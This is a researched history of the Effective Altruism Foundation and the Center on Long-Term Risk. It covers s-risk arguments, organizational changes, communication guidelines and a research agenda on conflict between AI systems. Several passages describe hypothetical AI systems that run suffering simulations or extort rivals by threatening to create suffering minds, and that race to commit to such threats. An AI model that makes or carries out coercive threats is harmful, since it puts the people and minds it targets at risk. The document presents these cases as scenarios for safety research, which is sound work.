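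Daniel thought deliberate cruelty was a very small part of the danger. People might create the first sentient programs without giving them any way to communicate, and so never notice that they suffer. An AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, might run sentient simulations to improve its methods. Two parties with no desire to be cruel might threaten each other and then carry out the threats. DiGiovanni later sorted s-risks into three types in the *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Incidental s-risks are side effects of some other goal, agential ones come from intentional harm, and natural ones occur without anyone's intervention.

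Althaus and Gloor argued that because there are many routes to disaster, the chance that at least one leads there may be fairly high even if each is improbable. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends entirely on the probability of each route. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, the combined chance is about 18%. If each has a 0.01% chance, it is about 0.1%. Neither the paper nor the talk gives such figures. Each route also requires a whole chain of events to happen, which lowers its probability.

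A subtler objection is that an indifferent AI could accidentally create happy minds as easily as suffering ones. Althaus and Gloor acknowledged this in a note and answered that what people value is complex, so a process that doesn't aim at it will probably miss it, while strong suffering seems to require fewer conditions. They added that anyone who gives suffering even a little priority should expect the bad accidents to outweigh the good. The second answer is stronger, but it works only for readers who already lean toward suffering-focused ethics.

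The argument also assumes that few people work on the problem. Daniel said FRI was the only organization in effective altruism that explicitly focused on s-risks. This was FRI's own claim, though Johnson accepted it and credited the institute with much of the growing interest in the subject. Daniel conceded that AI safety research institutes were already reducing s-risks to some degree, but he expected some easy opportunities to remain because nobody had designed that research with s-risks in mind. For example, making every superintelligent AI shut down after a thousand years would do little to prevent extinction, but it would prevent suffering from lasting for millions of years.

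All this matters only if people can do something now. Althaus and Gloor argued that avoiding the worst futures should be easier than achieving the best, which requires hitting a very small target. But even the easier goal requires foreseeing the total effects of acting now, and CLR later divided over whether anyone can do so, a problem known as cluelessness. Daniel claimed only that reducing s-risks was "at least minimally tractable" and mentioned some existing work on AI safety and policy, along with international cooperation that might prevent conflicts. To those who thought the subject too strange to win support, he replied that ten years earlier nearly everyone had ridiculed the risks of superintelligent AI.

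The last of these premises is the weakest. The others give a reasonable case for having a few people investigate s-risks, especially people who prioritize reducing suffering. But they don't show that anyone in 2017 knew how to reduce s-risks, and FRI mostly proposed more research.

### Mike Johnson's criticism

Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, admired FRI's aim but thought its philosophy of mind made the aim unreachable. He objected to functionalism, the view that consciousness consists of what a brain or other system does, whatever it is made of. Tomasik held a version of this view. He believed that "consciousness" is a loose category like "life" or "table", and that no hidden fact settles the borderline cases.

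Johnson objected that people with this view can't resolve disagreements about who suffers. Tomasik believed that many animals suffer greatly, while the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also thought of the mind as computation, was confident that animals aren't conscious. Johnson asked how functionalists could judge an AI if they can't agree about dogs. He also argued that there is no objective fact about which computation a physical object performs, so under some contrived interpretation, shaking a bag of popcorn would count as simulating a person being tortured. He proposed looking for an exact mathematical description of experience, which his own institute was trying to develop.

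Sotala replied that this wasn't really FRI's philosophy. He worked there but was skeptical that suffering has no objective definition, and none of the three papers he was preparing depended on that idea. Another researcher wrote that most of the team favored functionalism, but fewer shared Tomasik's reluctance to draw firm boundaries. Tomasik said he would still focus on suffering even if Johnson were right about consciousness. He added that FRI had planned to publish an article defending a different theory alongside his own, but nobody wrote it. Johnson accepted that FRI was less uniform than it looked from outside.

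Other readers replied to the popcorn argument that anyone reading a simulation into the popcorn has to do all the computing themselves. One commenter suggested a test from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, under which a process contributes nothing to a computation if access to it doesn't help anyone solve the problem faster. Tomasik thought the test was useful but conceded that any rule for excluding popcorn makes the theory a bit more arbitrary.

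Johnson's point about disagreement is harder to dismiss. As Sotala's answer implies, research on bargaining or decision theory can go ahead without a theory of consciousness. But a theory is needed to estimate how much suffering a future would contain, because the estimate depends on which machines feel anything. FRI could limit itself to clear cases, such as a detailed simulation of a human brain in pain, but this would leave out the simple worker programs in many of its scenarios. Johnson's alternative was also unproven, and no rival theory could settle the cases he raised.

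### Why the argument led to AI

In these works, nearly every way an s-risk could come about involves AI. Advanced AI could make it possible to settle other star systems, be sentient itself or create sentient programs, and pursue a goal for millions of years regardless of the harm to others. Daniel concluded that AI and artificial sentience were much more relevant to s-risks than pandemics or asteroids. A disaster shelter may save humanity, but it does little to improve the survivors' future. Althaus and Gloor thought it might even make that future worse if the survivors rebuilt with worse values.

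This also gave FRI a different task from that of most AI safety researchers, who were trying to make AI do what people want. Althaus and Gloor thought complete success unlikely and recommended "worst-case AI safety", research on making the failures less terrible. For example, an AI that tortures simulated people to extort concessions from a compassionate rival is a much worse failure than one that ignores human wishes. In February 2018 FRI published a proposal by Tobias Baumann for deflecting such threats, one of its first steps toward research on conflict between AI systems.

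## Giving up the German-speaking community work, 2017 to 2019

By the end of 2017, EAF's researchers had concluded that s-risks from AI deserved priority, but two thirds of EAF's 2018 budget was for other work. EAF raised money for other charities, supported local groups in the German-speaking countries and employed a small team to work on wild animal suffering. Over the next two years, it handed over or stopped expanding each of these activities.

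### The plans for 2018, 2019 and 2020

The table compares the Effective Altruism Foundation's plan for 2018 with those for 2019 and 2020. LEAN is the Local Effective Altruism Network, which supported groups worldwide.

| | Plan for 2018 | Plan for 2019 | Plan for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Berlin charity that raises money, builds the German-speaking community and researches s-risks | Conducts and coordinates research on reducing suffering, with a focus on s-risks from advanced AI | London non-profit building a global community of people who work on s-risks |
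| Full-time posts | 11 to 16, plus 2.5 for wild animals | 12 | 7.4 |
| Budget | 953,679 Swiss francs | $925,000 | $994,000 |
| German-speaking community | 28% of the budget; support for 32 local groups | Transfer to the Centre for Effective Altruism, LEAN and local groups | Handover complete |
| Raising for Effective Giving (REG) | Keep the best poker opportunities and turn to wealthy donors | Continue, without making growth a priority | Maintain, but don't expand |
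| Tax-deductible gifts to other charities | Free service in five countries | Service in three countries | Look for a successor |
| Grants for outside research | No fund yet | Expand the new EAF Fund | At least one open application round |

The number of staff positions fell by about half while the budget hardly changed. Spending per position was to rise from about $77,000 in 2019 to $134,000 in 2020, which EAF attributed to London's cost of living and the loss of free office space in Berlin.

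As a small first step, EAF renamed its outreach project "Community" and said it would now try to deepen people's involvement, because other organizations had already produced plenty of introductory material. It measured success mainly by the number of career coaching sessions. It also planned to count people who changed careers to reduce s-risks, including those who took a job to earn money for such work, so the project was already doing some recruiting for FRI's cause.

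A year later, Torges and Vollmer put research on s-risks first and announced the transfer of community building. They explained briefly that EAF wanted to focus on its core priorities. The project wasn't obviously failing. EAF had held more than 80 coaching sessions in 2018, and its own preliminary estimate was that the resulting career changes were worth at least $400,000 in donations to EAF.

A reader of the plan asked what distinguished the Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF's) research from that of other groups concerned with the long-term future, and guessed that location was part of it. EAF replied that the only difference was its philosophical focus, which in practice meant conflict involving AI systems. An organization that saw itself this way had little reason to keep leading the German-speaking movement. But EAF was less sure of its direction than the plan suggests. It later admitted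 that at the end of 2018 it had still been "substantially uncertain" about its strategic goals, and that it hadn't foreseen how much the new focus would change its employees' daily work.

By the time it wrote its plan for 2020, EAF was again building a community, this time of researchers and professionals anywhere in the world who could work on s-risks. It argued that the subject needed people who could connect computer science, economics, political science and philosophy. It planned to look for them among longtermists, who came from many backgrounds and partly shared its priorities. In 2019 EAF advised 13 people on careers or research and sent its first research newsletter to about 70 people.

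This plan exists in two versions. The original, on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers poker fundraising, tax-deductible gifts and the handover in Germany, and lists the handover among EAF's mistakes. The copy on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, *Our plans for 2020*, omits all three topics and replaces the organization's old name with the new one. Someone who read only the website copy could easily think the organization had always been a research group.

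### Raising for Effective Giving and the new grant fund

REG had collected about €3 million from the poker world by the end of 2017, and EAF found that further effort there raised little more. It decided to advise wealthy donors and foundations instead. It expected its conversations with them to lead to $10 million to $20 million in donations in 2018, but didn't take credit for this because it thought most of the money would probably have gone to the same charities anyway. Few of the new relationships produced results, and EAF dropped the idea in 2019.

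The poker players, meanwhile, gave far more than the $2 million EAF had hoped to raise through REG in 2018. EAF reported raising $5,160,435 that the players would not otherwise have given to such charities. About a third went to longtermist organizations. Nobody outside EAF checked what the players would have done without REG, but even if they would have given half the money anyway, the other half was more than twice EAF's annual budget. EAF still declined to expand REG, saying that it was hard to scale and that raising money for others did not directly serve EAF's main priorities.

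The case for keeping the tax-deduction service was weaker. EAF passed on $2,494,210 to other charities in 2018 and estimated that donors gave about $400,000 of this only because of the service. After subtracting expenses and the value of the staff's time, it estimated the net benefit at $57,851, not counting any benefit from drawing donors into effective altruism.

Torges and Vollmer also wanted to change how EAF used its own money. They now thought that the best opportunities were individual scholars, research groups and little-known organizations, and that EAF's old fundraising methods were badly suited to paying for these. In 2018 they launched the EAF Fund to make grants for research relevant to s-risks. EAF's board approved the managers, who included Lukas Gloor. According to EAF's announcement of the fund, one early grant freed a doctoral student from teaching so that he could study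 coordination between AI systems, including systems that can't communicate.

The fund held its first open round in 2019. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *First application round of the EAF Fund* explained that the fund's managers were interested in theories of rational decision-making and in AI policy, but advised most policy researchers not to concentrate on s-risks yet because the field was too young. They made six grants totaling $221,306. Another $600,000 remained unspent, partly because EAF had failed to hire someone to look for good projects. EAF therefore advised donors to support EAF itself rather than the fund.

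The fund continued after the organization later changed its name and legal form. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now lists 46 grants, the latest from March 2026. EAF paid out all the grants made before CLR became independent.

Donors lost some control over their gifts as EAF narrowed its work. Under the plan for 2018 they could still give to a particular project, but from 2019 every donation supported EAF's work as a whole, with possible exceptions for large gifts. In 2016 most donors who chose a project had preferred something other than FRI, so the new rule removed one way for donors to oppose the leadership's direction. The rule may have made little practical difference, since a very small number of donors already provided 80% of EAF's funding.

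### How German organizers filled the gap

In July 2019, organizers in Germany wrote in *Announcing plans for a German Effective Altruism Network* that EAF's support had ended and that no professional organization now looked after the country's local groups (Herwix, Schons, Zeidler and colleagues, 2019). Germany had no national body, unlike the Netherlands, France and Norway.

The organizers thought the Centre for Effective Altruism and LEAN were poorly placed to solve some local problems. Many groups had no bank account, for example, so the Centre had to send money for workshops to individual members, an arrangement that could fail when those members moved away. The organizers wanted to set up an association that would handle money for all the groups, run a shared website and hold regular retreats.

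They presented EAF's withdrawal mainly as an opportunity for the groups to organize themselves, and didn't accuse EAF of abandoning them. In the comments, someone from EAF explained that 2018 had seemed a good time for the handover because the Centre had just enlarged its groups team and begun giving grants to community builders. A former organizer of EAF's local group support welcomed the plan but warned against offering too many services. In his experience, groups often stopped using tools such as websites and contact databases once the initial enthusiasm faded or new people took over.

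EAF realized in August 2019 that it could have done more to ensure that someone took over national coordination, and it put some extra resources into the problem during the rest of the year. The organizers' description of the gap, in the plan they had published a month earlier, may have prompted this.

The new association, Netzwerk für Effektiven Altruismus Deutschland (NEAD), was founded on 5 October 2019 at a retreat in Cologne. In *Announcing the launch of the German Effective Altruism Network*, NEAD's founders said it would fill the gap EAF had left. They also wanted a more participatory organization. Anyone could join after two short interviews with experienced members, and members who committed to specific tasks could vote in the general assembly. At first NEAD couldn't offer donors a tax deduction, as EAF had long done for gifts to other charities.

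The groups survived the change, though some barely did. In 2020, Ilin, Oelfke and Jehn interviewed the groups' coordinators on behalf of NEAD and found 25 active groups in Germany, with about 150 active members. Six groups weren't sure they would continue, and many wanted more contact with the rest of the German community but had no easy way to get it. EAF's plan for 2018 included 32 groups, but some were outside Germany, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how many closed.

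No single organization replaced EAF. NEAD became EA Germany. By EA Germany's later account, volunteers ran the association in the meantime, while an organizer with a grant from the Centre worked separately from 2020 to 2022. Effektiv Spenden, a charity that passes donations on to other charities, ran the German-language website. By 2022 there were about 25 local and university groups, and more than 400 Germans attended that year's conference in Berlin. The movement evidently recovered, but it had spent most of 2019 without a national organization.

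EAF did finish one public campaign. It had asked Zurich to give 1% of the city's budget to effective charities, and in 2019 the city agreed to raise its annual development aid from $3 million to $8 million and to consider evidence of effectiveness. This was far less than the original proposal would have raised, but still a large result for a charity with a budget of under a million dollars.

### The communication guidelines

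The people EAF now wanted to work with were mostly longtermists who hoped for a large and flourishing future. Some of them distrusted a group whose moral views could make human extinction look attractive. EAF responded by doing less public moral advocacy and more research. In 2019 it also worked out two guidelines with Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. One was for writers who prioritize reducing suffering, and the other was for writers who mainly want to prevent extinction.

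In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried that people might try to cause human extinction, or obstruct those trying to prevent it, if they held three beliefs together: that the future will contain more bad than good, that they should do whatever seems best to them regardless of common sense or what anyone else thinks, and that they should act on their ideas literally. EAF already argued against acting on one's own judgment alone, and it didn't want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, so it proposed to do less to promote pessimism about the future. It knew of no case of such violence.

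The authors argued that an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire and so increase suffering. They also acknowledged their own interest in cooperating. Mistrust could exclude them from work on AI safety, while cooperation would give them joint retreats with leading researchers and better access to large donors.

They asked writers to do four things:

- discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks instead of how bad the future could be overall;
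- include some of the best arguments against suffering-focused views, going "beyond academic norms" if necessary;
- encourage cooperation and compromise;
- avoid graphic descriptions of suffering unless they were essential, and put them in context.

This applied to everything from personal blogs to scholarly publications, although writers could still share riskier texts privately among researchers. If cooperation and honesty conflicted, writers should choose honesty. EAF also said that people who advocated or committed serious violence were not welcome in the community.

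In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked people discussing longtermism to acknowledge that the future might contain great suffering even if humanity survives. He asked them to say when an argument assumes that creating many happy people is very valuable, or that future lives will be good on average. He also asked them to mention ways of preventing astronomical suffering, but only if they felt comfortable doing so and their audience was likely to be receptive. He marked this request as especially important to EAF. He suggested that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism consider asking Vollmer, Gloor or someone else familiar with s-risks for comments.

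Five organizations endorsed Beckstead's guidelines: Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality. So did Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and the researcher Carl Shulman. By July 2019, the arrangement had allowed EAF to comment on important material by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk.

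### Objections to the guidelines

Torges sent both documents on 18 July 2019 to Simon Knutsson, who had worked at FRI and was by then a doctoral student in Stockholm. Eight days later Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted. In the paper, Knutsson argued that traditional utilitarianism faces the same objection about destroying the world as negative utilitarianism. He refused, and before the end of July he asked FRI to remove him from its website.

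In an essay that October, Knutsson objected that a private agreement was influencing what academics wrote about ethics. EAF's guidelines suggested citing Beckstead's dissertation and works by several of his colleagues, and discouraged a view that Beckstead had argued against. Beckstead was also one of two people who investigated a $1 million grant that Open Philanthropy awarded EAF in July 2019. Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole motive, because several people behind the agreement had promoted moral theories that could justify killing.

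Knutsson asked both organizations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. Torges, as Knutsson recounts, said EAF didn't want to discuss the matter with him. Open Philanthropy referred him to its public page about the grant, where it said that speculative work on future suffering "needs to be communicated about carefully" and that it had felt ambivalent about EAF's work. EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest, and gave this grant as an example. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that there might have been no grant without the guidelines, but no published document shows that Open Philanthropy made them a condition of the grant.

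EAF decided in December 2019 to publish its guidelines. It conceded that it should have published them sooner and asked for feedback more systematically. In the comments on its plan for 2020, a reader argued that the bargain was uneven. People who value happiness and suffering equally already have reason to worry about astronomical suffering, the reader said, so they give up little by mentioning it, whereas EAF was asking people with suffering-focused views to present the case against their own ethics.

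Vollmer answered that both documents asked people to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's main concerns while representing their own views honestly. He thought balanced arguments would also persuade more people in effective altruism, and said most of the feedback had been positive. He promised to review the guidelines at the end of 2020 and drop them if necessary. He was right that Beckstead also asked for concessions on ethics, by having writers state their assumptions about the value of future lives. But Beckstead didn't ask them to present the best arguments against those assumptions, which EAF required of its writers.

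The unevenness is more fundamental than that, because whether the future is bad overall is partly a moral question. Someone with a high enough "normative exchange rate", in Althaus and Gloor's sense, can expect far more happiness than suffering and still think the future bad on balance. EAF acknowledged in its guidelines that most suffering-focused researchers expected a very positive future on empirical grounds. If such a researcher avoided saying that the future was bad overall, she would be leaving out a moral conclusion, not just a pessimistic forecast.

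The reader accepted that the exchange might be fair anyway, but asked whether people could still argue against working on extinction risks, or for voluntary human extinction. The reader also suggested having two organizations, with EAF working on s-risks while another argued openly for suffering-focused ethics. Vollmer said he had no time for a detailed public reply. He answered briefly that arguing against work on extinction risks seemed fine, but that arguing for voluntary human extinction might inspire something more dangerous, depending on the framing.

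## The move to London, the new name and legal independence

EAF moved from Berlin to London in late 2019. The group took the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020 and became legally independent at the end of 2021. The three changes had different reasons. For most of 2020 and 2021, CLR was a London research group that legally belonged to a foundation in Basel.

### From Berlin to Primrose Hill

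The new office was in Primrose Hill, a neighborhood in north-west London. The Effective Altruism Foundation expected to find and keep staff more easily there, and to work more closely with researchers and effective altruism organizations in London and Oxford. A team of six moved in, and EAF hoped that some of its remote researchers would join them during 2020. EAF had recently published a report on "disruptive" research groups and concluded from it that its own researchers should work closer together and lacked a leader.

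The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) held research workshops in Berlin in March 2019 and near London that November. Its *Investment Policy* (2019), which the board approved in December, lists EAF's locations as Basel and London.

Some people in EAF's network opposed the move and thought EAF hadn't considered it carefully. In its list of mistakes for 2019, EAF admitted that it had communicated the decision carelessly, but it did not call the decision itself a mistake.

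The pandemic soon took away much of the benefit of being near Oxford. According to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, CLR held no research workshops in 2020 and still didn't know at the end of the year when it could run events in person. It gave talks at seven organizations, including two research institutes in Oxford, but some of the others were in California, so its location may not have mattered much.

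The team grew anyway, to about ten full-time posts by the end of 2020 and about fourteen a year later. Many of the new people came through a summer research fellowship, which CLR first ran in 2020 and credited with at least four hires. The growth fits EAF's reasons for moving but doesn't prove them right, since EAF could have run a similar program in Berlin. It is harder to tell whether London helped CLR keep people, because some key staff left in 2021.

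In its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, CLR attributed the growth of its budget since the move mainly to the higher salaries it needed to pay because of London's cost of living. Higher salaries help explain the jump in spending per post in 2020, but the budget increase for 2021, to $1.83 million, came from hiring. The number of planned posts rose to 13.7, and spending per post stayed about the same.

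CLR later left Primrose Hill for Imperial Works, a building in Kentish Town, and by the end of 2022 it had spent about £560,000 on building improvements. It then decided to leave at the end of 2024. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) shows rent and maintenance of £602,134 that year, £115,000 set aside for restoring the old premises, and about £277,000 for writing off the improvements and furniture. Together these came to nearly £1 million, compared with £857,000 for staff. Excluding the write-off, which was for money CLR had already spent, the premises cost more than £700,000.

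The trustees didn't explain why CLR gave up the lease, but a funding shortfall that had forced it to cut its budget for 2023 may have been the reason. The new office, in a shared building in Camden, committed CLR to much less rent. The future rent it owed under its leases fell from £417,047 at the end of 2023 to £57,600 at the end of 2024.

### Why FRI and EAF needed a new name

EAF announced its new name on 6 March 2020, after planning to do so in January. It renamed its research project from FRI to CLR and also adopted CLR in place of EAF as the public name for most of its work. It did this mainly because its strategy had changed, but the move to Britain added practical reasons.

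The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) thought its old name, "Foundational Research Institute", was confusing and too grand for such a small group, and outsiders had said the same without being asked. British rules also protect the word "institute". CLR worried that the word suggested a focus on academic papers, when CLR also made grants, held workshops and advised people on careers. Some of its research was also in areas where academic publications are less common, such as deciding which grants to make.

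By the end of 2020, CLR was in contact with several universities about founding an institute, possibly for research on decision theory and AI. It thought a university institute would have more prestige than an independent group but less freedom in research, so it intended to set up the institute alongside CLR and transfer only part of CLR's work there.

The name "Effective Altruism Foundation" had suited a body that coordinated the movement in the German-speaking countries. But EAF had stopped doing this, and in Britain people could easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

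CLR wanted a name that described its work, made sense immediately, left room for future changes and sounded respectable to academics. It also wanted the name to be short, easy to pronounce, unique, appealing and memorable. Staff and community members collected more than 600 ideas and narrowed them down in stages, giving some thought to how the abbreviations would look. The core team came up with the winning name in a brainstorming session.

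### Leaving "suffering" out of the name

CLR deliberately left "suffering" out of its name. Based on feedback and its own experience, it believed that academics and others outside effective altruism associate the word with direct charity or with activism on present-day problems. It decided to express its focus on suffering in its tagline and mission statement instead. It thought "risk" would still suggest, to some degree, that it worked to prevent bad outcomes.

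This was reasonable for an organization that wanted help from computer scientists, economists and political scientists. An economist can study how AI systems might bargain without believing that suffering matters more than happiness, and might hesitate to join a group whose name seemed to require that belief. However, CLR didn't cite a survey of academics to support its worry.

The disadvantage is that the name is vague. "Long-term risk" could refer to climate change, nuclear waste or pensions, and longtermists would probably think first of human extinction. The name also leaves out the philosophical focus that, by EAF's own account, set its research apart.

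CLR's new name doesn't mention suffering. The tagline and mission statement could make up for this only as long as they mentioned suffering, and CLR's current statement of its goal doesn't. But the trustees wrote in their reports for both 2023 and 2024 that CLR aims to reduce the worst risks of astronomical suffering.

The new name also fit EAF's communication guidelines. CLR didn't mention them when it explained its choice, but both the name and the guidelines made it easier for people with other moral views to work with the organization.

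The name has been flexible enough for CLR to keep it while changing its main research subjects. It is less distinctive because the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has a similar name.

Readers of the Center on Long-Term Risk's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly approved. One asked whether to pronounce "CLR" as three letters or as "clear". CLR replied that relatively few people in its surveys had liked "clear", so it would use the letters, but would happily switch if "clear" caught on. Another reader pointed out that the letters sounded much like CEEALAR, the new acronym of the EA Hotel, a residence for effective altruists. Two others had wondered why the name used "on" rather than the more usual "for", until they realized that a "Center for Long-Term Risk" might seem to be promoting risk.

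One commenter liked the change because it might help effective altruism and longtermism develop separate identities and attract newcomers independently. Nobody in the discussion complained that the new name left out the word "suffering". This is weak evidence that the omission was harmless, because many forum readers already knew what the organization worked on, and the name was meant for academics and others outside the movement, who were unlikely to comment there.

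### The English charity

The new name didn't create a new legal body. CLR set up its English charity a year later.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Constitution*, dated 25 March 2021, sets up a charitable incorporated organisation, a legal form that lets an English or Welsh charity own property and sign contracts in its own name without being a company. The trustees are the only members, so they choose their own successors, and donors and staff have no vote. To change the constitution or close the charity, the trustees need a 75% majority at a general meeting or unanimous written agreement. The German organizers who had taken over EAF's community work chose a more open arrangement.

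The Charity Commission's *Governance CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* lists EAF's name as a previous name of the charity. This is slightly puzzling, because the charity's constitution used the name Center on Long-Term Risk more than three months before the charity was registered on 7 July 2021. Perhaps the founders began the application under the old name, or someone entered the name of the organization whose work the charity was taking over.

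The Charity Commission's *Governing document CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* lists research, grants, events, coaching and scholarships as ways to pursue the charity's educational purpose. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, the Swiss foundation's charter included promoting effective altruism as a philosophy and social movement. The English charity has no such duty, and its trustees describe it as only "loosely associated" with the movement.

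CLR's constitution provides for publishing the useful results of its research to the general public. CLR has always kept some research internal, and the trustees acknowledge that staff have shared certain documents only with selected outside researchers. This isn't necessarily a breach, because the constitution doesn't define "useful" or set a deadline for publication, and the trustees say that CLR may publish more of the work later.

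### Moving the work out of EAF

CLR usually dates the transfer to the end of 2021, but its *Annual report and financial statements* for 2023 gives "2021-22". The same accounts show that EAF handed over furniture, computers and building improvements worth £48,611 on 31 December 2021. CLR's plans for 2022 still included finishing the transfer of "most of" its activities from the Swiss body. The main transfer therefore probably happened at the turn of the year, with administrative work continuing into 2022.

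CLR kept practical ties to EAF after the legal separation. Of the five people on EAF's board in December 2019, four were trustees of the English charity by January 2022. EAF also kept giving CLR money and collecting donations for it. The German association and an American body called Effective Altruism Foundation, Inc., both sister organizations, did similar work, so at least four legal bodies have used some version of EAF's name. CLR advised all three on grants but never funded them. On CLR's recommendation, EAF made four grants totaling £63,900 in 2023 and another four totaling £9,724 in 2024.

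According to CLR's accounts, 81% of its income in its first accounting period, from July 2021 to December 2022, came from "related parties", meaning people or organizations with close ties to the charity. That share fell to 54% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. The accounts don't identify these donors, but EAF was presumably one of them. By this measure, CLR took about three years to become financially independent of the circle that had founded it. Related parties may have given without trying to influence its work, though.

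### The closing of EAF

The liquidation of the Swiss Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus began on 16 December 2024. The liquidator, Daniel Kestenholz, was one of the English charity's first three trustees, and the board member Amrit Sidhu-Brar ran CLR's operations until June 2024. EAF passed both restricted and unrestricted donations on to CLR.

The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in October 2026 that EAF had ceased operations in 2025. A year earlier, its trustees had written that EAF "opted to cease operations and began liquidation" in 2024. These statements can both be true if EAF decided to close in 2024 and finished its practical work in 2025, which would be natural because the liquidation began only two weeks before the end of 2024. The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation* page, which treats EAF as a family of organizations, also gives 2025, and the German Stiftung für Effektiven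 Altruismus gives the same year for the end of its own operations.

Such a gap is normal under Swiss law. *Auflösung, Liquidation und Löschung juristischer Personen* (2024), a leaflet from Basel's commercial register office (Handelsregisteramt des Kantons Basel-Stadt), explains the procedure. A foundation's supervisory authority must order its dissolution, after which the foundation continues to exist only to be wound up. Its liquidators pay its debts, collect what others owe it and distribute what is left.

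The liquidators must also publish a notice inviting creditors to make claims. They must normally wait at least twelve months after this notice before the foundation can be removed from the register, or three months if a licensed auditor confirms that the debts are paid and nobody else's interests are at risk. The tax authorities must then agree to the removal, which can take from a few weeks to several years. EAF could therefore have stopped all its charitable work in 2025 and still existed legally well into 2026.

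## Conflict between AI systems as the main research subject

By the end of 2019, FRI, soon to become CLR, was working mainly on AI conflict, meaning costly bargaining failures, carried-out threats or war involving advanced AI systems. Jesse Clifton, who had joined part-time while studying for a PhD in statistics, turned this interest into a research program. His research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), examines how powerful AI systems might fail to reach agreements and what researchers could do about it now. It draws on writings by Lukas Gloor, Caspar Oesterheld, Daniel Kokotajlo and Johannes Treutlein, and on discussions at the organization's workshops. Clifton began posting the agenda online in December 2019, and CLR's website dates it to January 2020.

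### Why a group worried about suffering studied bargaining

The Center on Long-Term Risk considered conflict one of the most important and neglected possible causes of s-risks, and one of the easiest to address. It worried most about threats by AI systems, or by people using them, against those with altruistic values.

An AI that doesn't care about people might ignore them or kill them for their resources, but it has no particular reason to make them suffer. An AI that makes threats does, because a threat works only if it targets something the victim cares about. If the victim is an AI acting for compassionate people, the most effective threat could be to create huge numbers of suffering minds. The threatening AI would probably prefer not to do this, but it might still carry out the threat if bargaining broke down, to protect its reputation or because it had committed itself in advance.

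The subject also suited the organization's effort to improve relations with other longtermists, since almost no one wants a war between AI systems.

Clifton expected capable AI systems to bargain on behalf of powerful actors, or to become powerful actors themselves. Failed negotiations can do more damage when the parties are more powerful. He also thought AI might change how bargaining works, because AI systems may be better than people at binding themselves to a course of action, modifying themselves or building successors, and predicting one another.

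Two AI systems that obey rival governments could still end up fighting, so making each AI obedient wouldn't solve the problem. People using powerful but narrow AI tools could also end up in such conflicts.

The argument requires more than one powerful actor. Clifton acknowledged that a single dominant system would seem safer in this respect, at least once it had achieved dominance, but scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest. The agenda makes a good case for studying AI conflict, but Clifton didn't estimate how likely such conflict was or how often it would involve vast suffering.

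### How rational agents can fail to agree

War between rational agents is puzzling because both sides could do better by agreeing on a result similar to the one they expect from fighting and avoiding the waste. Clifton took three possible explanations from the political scientist James Fearon. The parties may have private information about their strength, be unable to commit to a settlement, or be fighting over something they can't divide.

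Clifton thought the last explanation was the weakest. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, a war would cost each 20, and the first country has a 60% chance of winning. War is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. A lottery that gives the whole territory to the first country with 60% probability, and otherwise to the second, is worth 60 to the first and 40 to the second, so both prefer it to war. Clifton imagined that the countries might run this lottery on a war simulator they both trust.

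The lottery works only if both countries agree about the 60%, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Suppose the second country privately believes that its own chance of winning is 70%. War now seems worth 40 to the first country and 50 to the second, so they can still divide 100 in a way that satisfies both, for example with a lottery. But if war cost each side only 10, they would want at least 50 and 60, which add up to more than 100. Using a more general model, the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay similarly found that when countries have private information about strength, a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough.

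The loser of the lottery must also accept the result. Commitment can be a problem even when nobody has secrets. A country that expects its rival to grow stronger may prefer to fight now, because the rival can't credibly promise not to demand more later.

AI could make commitments much easier. Clifton cited the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. In a prisoner's dilemma, two selfish players normally betray each other even though both would do better by cooperating. In Tennenholtz's version, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and betrays otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching.

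Unfortunately, the same ability could make threats more credible. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, and by then it is too late to influence the victim. A victim who knows this can safely ignore a one-time threat from a rational opponent, unless the opponent has visibly bound itself to follow through.

This could lead to a race to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. In Clifton's version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 and the other loses 1, but both lose 10 if they crash. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window first, and lets the other see it, wins. If both do it at once, they crash. Kokotajlo described this as the "commitment races" problem in 2019. Transparency may not help, because a driver has less reason to throw out her steering wheel if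 the other can't see it.

Clifton suggested a more careful kind of commitment, in which an agent binds itself to carry out a threat only if the other side refuses a particular division of the prize. If both agents use the same rule for choosing a fair division, they never need to fight. He admitted that this was brittle, because agents with different ideas of fairness would still clash.

Disagreement over fairness became a major theme of CLR's work in 2020. Two developers could each train a well-meaning AI that insists on a fair deal, and the two systems could still fail to agree because they had learned different standards of fairness or started with different beliefs about the world. According to its review of that year, CLR hoped that developers could reduce this danger by coordinating on certain features of their systems. It also began building software tools to study such problems in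 AI systems that learn by interacting with one another.

### Surrogate goals

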